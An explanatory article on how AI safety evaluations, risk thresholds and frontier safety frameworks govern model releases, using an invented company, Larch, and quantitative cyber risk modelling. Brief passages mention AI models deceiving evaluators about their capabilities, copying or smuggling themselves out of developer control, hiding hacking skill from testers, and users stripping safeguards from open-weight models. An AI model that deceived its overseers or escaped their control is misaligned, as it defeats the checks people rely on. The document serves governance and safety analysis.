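# How safety evaluations can decide whether an AI model is released

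## When is a safety evaluation binding on a release?

Developers test advanced AI models for dangers before releasing them to people outside the company. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Most policies on these tests concern very large-scale harm from frontier models, the general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

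A safety evaluation is binding when its result settles the release decision under a rule that existed beforehand and that those who want the launch cannot waive alone. Many results have less force than that. A bad result does not stop a launch by itself, because people have to work out what it means and what to do about it. According to *R-BED* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing AI systems, organisations usually have to devise that step on their own.

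### What developers test, and how they release

Capability tests measure what a model could help someone do, or could do on its own. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common concerns were help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described one possible test design in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). Two groups of people with about as much expertise as a real attacker work on a task, one group with the model and one without, and the testers measure the difference in success.

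Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do unprompted, such as whether it deceives its developers. Fewer policies cover this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required dependable evidence that the most dangerous class of model would not start catastrophic tasks unless explicitly told to.

Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering those requests out, and limiting who gets an account. Experts test safeguards by attacking them, which is called red-teaming. Anthropic expected this to take at least many dozens of hours per subject. A model may be capable of serious harm and still be hard to misuse, so OpenAI planned in 2023 to run the same evaluations with and without safeguards. The runs without safeguards would include versions of the model tuned for misuse.

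A developer's own staff are often the first people to use a new model. This internal deployment does not count as a release, though it carries its own risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than on releases. They cite research suggesting that companies may largely lack governance mechanisms for internal use.

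Releases differ in how much control the developer keeps. Under limited access, only vetted users can use the model. Anthropic gave the example of offering biology skills useful for cancer research to a small group of researchers. Under general access, anyone may sign up, but the model stays on servers where the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's numerical parameters, so anyone can copy, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. Anthropic doubted that a model in its higher-risk class could pass red-teaming if its weights were open, because users can train the safeguards away.

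A test score that rules out open weights can still allow release to vetted customers. OpenAI listed restricting a model to trusted parties as one possible remedy for a high score, so an unfavorable evaluation may in practice limit who gets the model instead of preventing its release.

### The chain from test to consequence

Five links connect a test to a halted launch: the test result, an estimate of the risk, a comparison of that estimate with a limit, a decision, and a consequence for anyone who disregards it. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares its analysis with them. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and assesses again, and it releases the product only once the risk is acceptable. A diagram in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) shows much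 the same sequence, from "What could go wrong?" to "Deploy or block".

In an invented example, a company called Larch plans to release a new AI model on 1 June. In testing, the model takes over two of ten simulated hospital networks. Larch's security staff have a risk model, a step-by-step account of how the AI model could lead to harm. It includes estimates of how many criminals would try, how many would get past the filters, and how many hospitals would fail to stop them. The staff estimate a 3 per cent chance that someone uses the AI model to close an emergency ward within a year, which is above the 1 per cent that Larch's policy allows. The head of safety refuses to sign off on the release, and the launch waits while engineers strengthen the filters. Anyone who released the model anyway would have to answer to the board.

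Any of these links can break. The testers may have had only one afternoon and no proper hacking tools, while a patient attacker would break into six networks. If nobody built a risk model, the people at the meeting see only "two of ten", which alarms the security team and reassures the product team. The policy may forbid only "significant" help to criminals, which is open to interpretation, or it may not cover cyberattacks at all. The decision may rest with the head of product, who has already announced the release date. Or the head of safety may say no, but if Larch launches anyway and nobody faces consequences, the next head of safety probably won't object.

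A safety policy may have no threshold for the capability being tested, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that something like this happened in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a long simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" under its framework, introduced safeguards and launched an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the same exercise in six of ten attempts when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it, but this triggered no protocol in Anthropic's policy, because the policy had no threshold for cyber capabilities. The comparison covers only the rules. A developer can hold back a model even if no rule requires it, but outsiders then have nothing to check the decision against.

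### The vocabulary of limits

Corporate risk management has a set of terms for limits and for what happens at them. Larch's case supplies an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | At Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk appetite | The amount and kind of risk an organisation states it is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims | Some added risk of petty fraud; next to none to human life |
| Risk tolerance | The limit for one particular risk, derived from the risk appetite | For attacks on hospitals, a very small increase |
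| Risk threshold | A limit stated in terms of likelihood and severity of harm | At most a 1 per cent chance a year that the model helps to close an emergency ward |
| Capability threshold | A limit stated in terms of what a model can do, as a stand-in for a risk threshold | The model takes over no more than one of ten simulated networks |
| Safety margin | The distance kept below a limit to allow for errors in testing and for later changes | The limit is one network, although staff think real danger starts at three |
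| Residual risk | The risk that remains once safeguards are in place | The chance of a closed ward with the stronger filters switched on |
| Sign-off | Formal approval by a named person or body, without which a release may not go ahead | The signature of the head of safety |
| Override | A decision to proceed against a recommendation or a failed test | The chief executive launches on 1 June all the same |

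Aviation uses risk thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold mainly captures the possibility of harm and often neglects outside factors, such as who the attackers are. A model that breaks into two networks out of ten would pose less risk in a country with well-defended hospitals than in one where half the hospitals run software from 2009.

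Crossing a capability threshold does not usually forbid a release either. It calls for more safeguards, and the launch may go ahead once they are adequate. That leaves the question of how much residual risk is too much, and METR found no consensus on this in the March 2025 edition of its comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets a more modest standard, that several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. This standard would also work for capability thresholds, but a threshold worded as "significant help" would not meet it.

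Anthropic's 2023 policy is an example of a safety margin. The company committed to testing a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed to have the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become a real concern. Training could then continue during testing without the model passing that point before the next test.

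### Three conditions for a binding result

The rule for release has to be set before anyone knows the result, because it is easy to put the limit just above a known score. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a method for assessing generative AI in business, calls for a single meeting of the business owner, the model's owner, the risk function and the head of the evaluation. They set the thresholds before they see any results, then sign the document. Any later change is recorded as a deviation.

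AI developers have a decent argument for keeping more discretion, since their tests are crude and a threshold may turn out to be in the wrong place. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a triggered threshold led to a pause in training if the required security measures were not ready, and then to an analysis of whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, the company could write new tests and carry on, but only after changing the policy, which required approval from the board of directors after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. How much such a provision weakens the rule depends on who has the power to revise it.

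A safety evaluation is binding only if the people who want the launch cannot waive the release rule on their own. A chief executive who needs the board's consent to override a failed test is still constrained. Formal independence can also mean little in practice. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company's leadership, in consultation with the board, appointed the members and chair of the group that advised it on catastrophic risk.

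Finally, whoever ignores the rule has to face a consequence, such as a fine, dismissal or an embarrassing public disclosure. Someone must also notice the breach. Anthropic assigned a staff member to report every quarter to the board and the trust on how well the company was keeping its commitments, including any deficiencies, and promised a channel for reporting non-compliance anonymously. These measures make a breach easier to detect, but the policy attached no penalty to one.

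### Advice, internal gate, board veto, legal duty

Evaluation results can have more or less force in a release decision. For example, OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which the company has since replaced, gave them three different degrees of force.

Its Safety Advisory Group weighed the evidence and recommended a course of action, but the chief executive or a deputy made the decision. The text stated that leadership could decide without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". Leadership could therefore reject even excellent advice to meet a launch date.

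The same document also contained an internal gate, a rule that blocks a release until the model meets a condition or a named person signs off. Only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place could be released. The rule had no written exceptions, but its strength depended on who decided that a model was "medium", and that was again the leadership. A gate is stronger when someone outside the company must also approve the release. OpenAI described such an arrangement in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, in which a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft had to approve decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold.

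The board of directors sat above the gate and could reverse a leadership decision or order a different course. The framework had documents sent to the board automatically so that it could do this. A board veto takes the final decision away from the people running the launch, but the directors have to choose to use it, and the launch goes ahead if they do nothing. A routine gate applied every week may therefore stop more launches than a veto that has never been used.

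A legal duty adds a consequence from outside the company. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to both legal regimes and covers the company's released models and, in some cases, models in internal use. However, the Californian law holds developers only to what their own frameworks say, so a company that writes a vague threshold has to comply only with that vague threshold.

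### How frontier safety frameworks arose

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on thresholds, tests and safeguards for its most capable models. The idea dates from 2023, and Anthropic credits the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR, with first suggesting it. Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Version 1.0 of its policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories, with stricter security and safeguards at each level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models advanced faster than its precautions, and expected its limits to be "difficult, binding constraints". It has since rewritten the policy. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*,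 which graded the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy from "low" to "critical". A model that still scored "critical" with safeguards in place could not even be developed further, except to make it safer.

Governments then secured promises from more companies to follow this practice. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to release models only if it judged that residual risk would stay below them, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and the companies would set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio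 welcomed the commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but said that regulation would have to accompany them. At the same summit, twenty-seven nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Four more companies joined the commitments later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of which set conditions for halting a deployment.

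## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own limits. Larch chose to allow a 1 per cent chance that someone uses its model to close an emergency ward. Banks have a procedure for making such choices, and much of it would suit an AI developer.

### How a risk appetite statement works

An organisation records its risk appetite in a written statement. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, published a guide to writing one in 2013. *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* is for large financial institutions and the officials who supervise them.

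A bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft its risk appetite statement together, and the board of directors approves it. At some institutions, senior managers approved the statement and the directors only "noted" it. The Financial Stability Board observed that directors who approve a statement tend to understand it better. It also advised supervisors to check board minutes for signs that the directors had approved management's proposal without questioning it. Directors who approve the statement also have to question managers about activities outside it, make sure that someone deals with breaches, and see that pay schemes encourage staff to stay within the limits.

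A bank starts with its risk capacity, the most risk it could take on before it ran short of capital or cash or failed in its obligations to customers. Its risk appetite has to fit within that capacity. Managers then divide the appetite into limits for each business line and type of risk, which works only if the risks are measured in a way that lets them be added together. A bank that will lose at most $100 million in a bad year might allow $60 million to its mortgage business and $40 million to its traders. If the mortgage business wants $70 million, the traders have to give up $10 million or the bank has to raise more capital. The Financial Stability Board calls all of these limits "risk limits" and avoids "tolerance" because different authors use that word in slightly different ways.

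The chief risk officer monitors the limits independently of the people who run the business. A business head who breaches a limit must report it promptly to the risk officer, who takes serious cases to the chief executive and the board. The bank's policy should cover when to tell the supervisor. A bank should not simply copy its competitors' limits or adopt the legal maximum as its own limit.

The method carries over to AI with one large gap. A bank's losses fall first on its own capital, which gives it a rough measure of how much it can lose. An AI developer whose model helps someone start an epidemic has no comparable reserve to absorb the harm, and most of the victims will never have dealt with the company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore separates business risks, such as lawsuits and a damaged reputation, from risks to society. A developer could write an excellent statement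 about its business risks that hardly mentions the risks to society.

### A statement for an AI developer

Larch's statement might read as follows.

> Larch builds general-purpose AI models and sells access to them over the internet. We want to offer strong programming help, including to people who defend computer networks, and we accept some risk in doing so. We accept that our models may add to petty fraud, and we will spend money to limit it. We accept next to no added risk to human life, whatever the revenue. For attacks on hospitals, we tolerate only a very small increase over what would happen without our models. We will not release a model if we estimate a greater than 1 per cent chance that, with its safeguards on, someone will use it within twelve months to close an emergency ward that would otherwise have stayed open. The chief executive, the head of safety and the head of finance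 wrote this statement. The board approved it on 3 March and will review it within a year. The head of safety reports any breach to the board within two days.

The second paragraph contains the risk appetite, the third a risk tolerance and the fourth a risk threshold. Larch's staff can then use their risk model to find the test score that corresponds to 1 per cent, and that score becomes the capability threshold.

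Small differences in wording change how strict the threshold is. A limit of 1 per cent a month would allow a chance of about 11 per cent over a year. Twelve months fits the business cycle, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so a one-year limit could miss it. The words "would otherwise have stayed open" apply the legal "but-for" test, under which the model counts as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Larch also doesn't name a country. American nuclear regulators assess individual risk within one mile of a plant and risk to the wider population within fifty miles, but a cyberattack can reach any hospital with an internet connection.

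### Four ways to fix a limit

Suppose stronger filters have brought Larch's estimated risk down from 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent. Another filter would halve it to 0.3 per cent, but would cost $200,000 and delay release by two weeks. A rival already sells a model with a risk of 0.5 per cent.

The simplest rule is an absolute limit on the probability of a given harm. With a limit of 1 per cent, Larch may launch at 0.6 per cent without buying the second filter. At 1.1 per cent it may not launch, even if the model would protect far more hospitals than it endangered. Most regulators seem to have taken their figures from other industries or countries, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, and many use a one-in-a-million chance of death per person per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an event with 1,000 deaths, British regulators accept a probability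 of one in a million a year in the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss regulators accept one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. Such a wide gap suggests that regulators rely on custom as much as calculation when they set these limits.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from a British safety law of 1974 and usually involves two limits. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, the organisation doesn't have to reduce the risk further. Between the two, it has to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the British nuclear industry, the upper limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per plant per year that a member of the public dies, and the lower limit is 1 in a million.

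If Larch keeps 1 per cent as its upper limit and picks 0.01 per cent as its lower one, it has to buy the second filter, since $200,000 is a small price for halving the risk. It would not have to close its whole programming service to remove the last tenth of a percentage point. Under ALARP, a developer therefore cannot stop working on safety merely because it has got under the limit. Critics call the principle vague and say that it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. The vagueness is a particular problem where the developer decides for itself what a delay costs, because a two-week delay can look very expensive just before a rival's launch.

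Other rules compare the new risk with the risk already present. The GAMAB principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. AI developers often speak of marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a model and some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use many baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline is its rival's model, Larch may not launch with a risk of 0.6 per cent but may launch with 0.3 per cent, which it reaches with the second filter. If the rival's model carried a risk of 4 per cent, however, Larch could have launched its original model, which had a risk of 3 per cent.

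A moving baseline can also let the total risk climb unnoticed. If each model is allowed to add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of the last one, ten releases can add two points without any of them breaking the rule. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls this a "slippery slope", especially with open weights, because earlier models can't be withdrawn. A fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with textbooks and an internet search, is safer. The increase should also be measured in absolute terms, since a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

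The remaining approach weighs harms against benefits. Larch could launch at 2 per cent if the model would prevent enough attacks elsewhere, and might have to withhold a nearly harmless model that was useless. Maritime regulators have worked out how much benefit to society should outweigh the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation and used company revenue to estimate the benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that this would work badly for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as basic scientific discoveries. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis copes poorly with high uncertainty and with harms that nobody can quantify. The people who benefit may also not be the people who are harmed.

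For very large harms, the best approach is probably to set an absolute ceiling on risk and require developers to reduce risk below it as far as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The ceiling does not loosen when a competitor behaves badly, and the ALARP requirement keeps pressure on developers to improve. But this approach requires a usable estimate of the risk, which AI developers often lack.

### The European Union's text

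The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, lets developers choose among these rules but requires them to write down their choice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The Code concerns "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

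The central promise is Commitment 4, reproduced in the online collection *AI Act Documents*. Signatories promise to specify their "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed with developing, selling or using it. Under Measure 1.1, they must describe and justify the criteria, including their risk tiers, and outline the safeguards that each tier would require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far, and disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed, and by what process.

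The Code follows the usual cycle of assessing, adding safeguards and assessing again. At a minimum, it requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market. Its preamble gives the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

The Code also requires a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin has to allow for three sources of error. The model may become more capable after the assessment, the testers may have failed to bring out everything it can do, and users may bypass or disable the safeguards. At Larch, staff who think real danger starts at three simulated networks out of ten would have to explain why a limit of one leaves enough room for these errors.

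A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. By then it may well have seen most of the test results, so the deadline alone does not stop it from setting its risk limit just above a known score. Doing so is harder to hide because each update needs a dated changelog with reasons, and the EU's AI Office gets access to the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation. METR (2025) has released a free template for such a framework, based mainly on the Code. It includes a section on deciding whether risk is acceptable, but the company still chooses the acceptable level.

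### Two proposals for thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A company would first set risk thresholds, such as a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime. It would use these to choose its capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. One advantage is that a company that expresses cyber risk and biological risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can avoid accidentally being strict about one and lax about the other.

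In their view, risk thresholds should for now "inform" decisions rather than determine them, because estimates of AI risk are very unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. Crossing a risk threshold might therefore oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. A company could also keep a capability threshold unchanged despite a worrying risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability was very useful.

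This is a reasonable response to bad data, but a risk threshold used in this way is not binding by itself. A strict rule, however, rewards whoever produces the lowest estimate. Koessler and her co-authors suggest, as one remedy, having different groups assess different steps of an attack. One group would estimate how much the model helps someone conceive a biological attack, another how much it helps them acquire the material, and so on. This would make it harder for any one group to steer the final figure.

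Deepika Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, cover more kinds of risk in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their eight kinds include discrimination and mass unemployment, and they ask for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Four of their proposals show the range.

| Risk | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The model is substantially more useful for malicious purposes than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals |
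| Model autonomy | The model can copy itself, or can smuggle itself out of the developer's control |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
| Socioeconomic disruption | The system can displace a substantial number of jobs, with nothing such as a basic income to keep large groups out of poverty |

They also suggest safety margins, such as setting the threshold for a model with open weights halfway to the level of a human expert. Some thresholds should apply to the model without its safeguards, because users can often get round them. Developers also need to decide how to treat statistical uncertainty. Suppose the limit is a 10-point improvement in attackers' success and a trial finds an improvement of 8 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 14. The model passes if developers compare the average with the limit,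 but fails if they use the upper end of the interval. Raman and colleagues recommend a larger trial when the interval includes the limit.

The paper defines "substantial" only as "something greater than detectable". Two evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model had reached that level, although the paper calls for thresholds on which evaluators would agree. In places it leaves the percentages blank for others to fill in. Most of the eight thresholds therefore need a number before anyone could use them to stop a release.

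### What developers publish

Developers mostly publish capability thresholds and leave out the risk thresholds that might justify them. In April 2026, Ziosi and colleagues described two main patterns in the previous year's frameworks. Crossing one of Meta's thresholds would lead to outcomes such as not releasing a model or stopping its development, while each higher threshold at Anthropic and OpenAI called for stricter safeguards. So the same score may have different consequences at different companies, and outsiders have trouble comparing them.

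Nobody can tell whether a capability threshold is set at the right level unless the acceptable level of risk has been stated. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a threshold may even be too strict if the company has ignored how likely the harm is.

Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers often omit the safety margin. Google is a partial exception, with an "early warning" level below its actual threshold for help with cyberattacks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed the early warning level. Google said that a later version might reach the threshold itself and that the company had sped up its work on safeguards. A margin ought to work this way, but it helps only if the warning leaves enough time to finish the safeguards.

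### The total across several risks

A bank starts with the total risk it will accept and divides it up. AI developers tend to judge each risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues found that the developers' frameworks often don't include a way to combine the results. The total can be much larger than any single risk. If Larch had five thresholds, each allowing a 1 per cent chance a year of a different disaster, and the disasters were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 4.9 per cent. If ten companies did the same, the chance of at least one disaster among them would be almost 40 per cent.

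Regulators can set a single limit for several risks, as the United States did for rocket launches. It used to limit the risks from explosive debris, toxic release and blast separately, at 30 in a million each. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recounts that the country later switched to one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits. The old limits were easy to add because they used the same unit.

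Capability thresholds have no common unit, so evaluators cannot add "two of ten simulated networks" to "substantial help with a virus". Some harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of trust, are hard to measure, and risks may also make each other worse, as when a model that deceives its testers hides its skill at hacking. Traditional risk management sometimes lets an improvement in one area offset a deterioration in another. Larch might then argue that its model prevents enough bank fraud to justify a slightly higher risk to hospitals, though patients would probably disagree. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, but it seems that it should when the harm could be thousands of deaths.

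### Company, standards body or state

Developers know their models best. They see the test results first, know how customers use the product, and can change a badly placed threshold in days. Banking offers some support for letting them decide, since each bank writes a risk appetite statement to suit its own business. But a supervisor checks the bank's work, and the bank has its own capital at stake. Newman and colleagues argue that companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough", and point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products. A company that profits from a launch while other people bear most of the risk has a reason to set the limit too high.

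If a standards body got every developer to use the same scale and the same margin, customers and officials could see which model was riskier, and no company would lose business by being the only strict one. Standards bodies also already have methods for this, since the international standard IEC 31010 describes ALARP and cost-benefit analysis. But Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI-specific standards date from before frontier AI and that experts still disagree on many basic points. It is also doubtful that an industry-led body would be independent. Newman and colleagues would not necessarily call existing cross-industry initiatives independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of their money.

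The state has the most legitimate claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, but they want companies to start setting thresholds now. Choosing a limit means deciding how much a human life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. In American aviation, the regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen, and many specialists seem to want something similar for AI. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* cites a survey by Uuk and colleagues (2024) in which 51 to 78 per cent of experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately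 when a model crosses one.

Leaving the decision to states has problems too. A regulator needs a lot of expertise to check a company's risk estimates, and may have to produce its own estimates. Countries also differ in how much harm they can withstand, since damage to a power grid that a rich country could repair might be catastrophic in a poor one. A model on the internet is available in both, so it is unclear which country's risk limit should apply.

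The three candidates could share the decision, because setting a limit involves several jobs. A government could decide how much harm is tolerable, a standards body could specify how to measure it, and the developer could choose the capability thresholds and prove that its model stays within the limit. Raman and colleagues favour much the same division between governments and developers. It leaves the moral judgement to the institution that answers to the public and the technical work to the people who have the model. Under the July 2025 Code, the developer still does most of the moral and technical work, and the AI Office reads the developer's reasons.

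## How does a test result become a yes or a no?

Once a limit exists, the developer has to work out whether a new model would stay within it. Larch cannot directly compare a test score of "two of ten simulated networks" with a limit of a 1 per cent yearly chance of an emergency ward closing. It needs a risk model to turn the score into an estimate of harm, and a decision rule to turn that estimate into a yes or a no.

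Developers usually choose safeguards from the test score alone, without estimating the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that if nobody measures the risk, nobody can tell how far the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method for estimating the risk. Researchers at SaferAI led both projects and borrowed much of the method from nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

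### Building a risk model without AI

A risk model describes one route to harm, so the developer has to choose which scenarios to model. For cyberattacks, the methodology paper lists attackers, targets and methods that can be combined in 560 ways. The researchers kept nine combinations, ranging from email scams by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They preferred attacks that had often happened before and that AI seemed likely to help with. This tends to leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which they expect to be a small part of the danger over the next twelve months. A model could pass in all nine scenarios and still be very useful for a tenth kind of attack, so the scenarios used for a release decision have to cover a large share of the danger together.

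Each scenario has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Multiplying them gives the expected damage per year.

The chance of success takes the most work to estimate. The researchers split an attack into stages, such as getting into the network, gaining an administrator's powers, moving to other machines and encrypting the files. The attacker has to complete every stage, so the model multiplies together the chances of completing each one, assuming the previous stage worked. An attacker with a 76 per cent chance at each of ten stages would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. If AI raised each chance to 80 per cent, the total would be almost 11 per cent, so a small gain at every stage can greatly increase the overall chance of success. If the attacker needs only one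 of two independent routes to work, the chance that at least one does is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B). For example, routes with chances of 30 and 20 per cent give a combined chance of 44 per cent.

Small stages are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help most. But experts may each picture a different attack, so the combined figure may not describe any attack that someone would carry out.

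The next step is to estimate the risk without AI. One of the nine scenarios concerns criminal gangs of about ten people who attack companies with yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. They get in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues started from an estimated 700 criminal partners of the main ransomware suppliers. They estimated that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, 80 of those 200 attack companies of the right size, 32 of those 80 both steal and encrypt data, and 10 of those 32 get in through a software flaw.

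They had three ways of estimating how many attempts each gang makes in a year. The gang's working hours suggested 150, records of past successes suggested 350, and the steady income needed to keep the members motivated suggested 400. They settled on 200. They put the chance of success at 6.4 per cent and the damage at about $0.8 million, most of it the cost of recovery rather than the ransom. The result is:

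10 gangs × 200 attempts × 6.4 per cent × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

The ranges behind this figure are very wide. The researchers thought there could be anywhere from 1 to 40 such gangs, each making 75 to 500 attempts a year, so the total could be as low as 75 or as high as 20,000. As a check, they calculated that if every ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these gangs, victims would pay about $600 million a year in ransoms. One estimate of actual payments in 2024 was $813 million. This is reassuring, although the check reuses some of the same assumptions about how many criminals there are.

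The methodology paper reports a more direct test of the review process. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a risk model, along with the reasons for them, and sent the model to a cybersecurity expert for review, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers notice bad numbers, though the test involved only one expert and one risk model.

Some dangers, such as an AI system escaping human control, have no such starting point because they could not happen without AI.

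### Estimating what the model adds

To link test scores to the factors in the risk model, the researchers used two public sets of tests: Cybench, with 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to suppose that a given task was the hardest an AI model could reliably complete, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimated how likely a gang with full access to that model would be to get through this stage of the attack.

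The experts' answers form a scale that converts test scores to probabilities. The developer can look up a new model's score on this scale without consulting the experts again. This matters for a binding rule because the developer can build and publish the scale before anyone knows how the model will score.

Good expert estimates take a lot of work to collect. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each made 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario alone. For every estimate, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. Even so, one expert seems to have ignored the starting figure, giving a number three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

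A computer then combines the ranges using Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a random value for each factor from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The output is a spread of possible values for yearly damage.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they told to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. They compared its answers with the experts' on the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of gangs were often much lower, by up to 70 per cent. As a result, the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's, a gap that could easily decide whether a model passes.

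The best AI models of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to lower it in the other two. The AI estimator's explanation was that the tools would hinder skilled attackers, but the researchers think the drop also came from the estimator giving narrower ranges than those in the starting figures. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

The last step is to subtract the harm that safeguards prevent. The nine cyber models skip this step and assume that attackers can use everything the AI model can do, because determined users could still get round the safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. If only one attacker in four got that access and the rest got no help, the added risk would fall by three-quarters. The cyber models also leave out improvements in victims' defences,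 which would lower the risk further.

### Matching safeguards to scores

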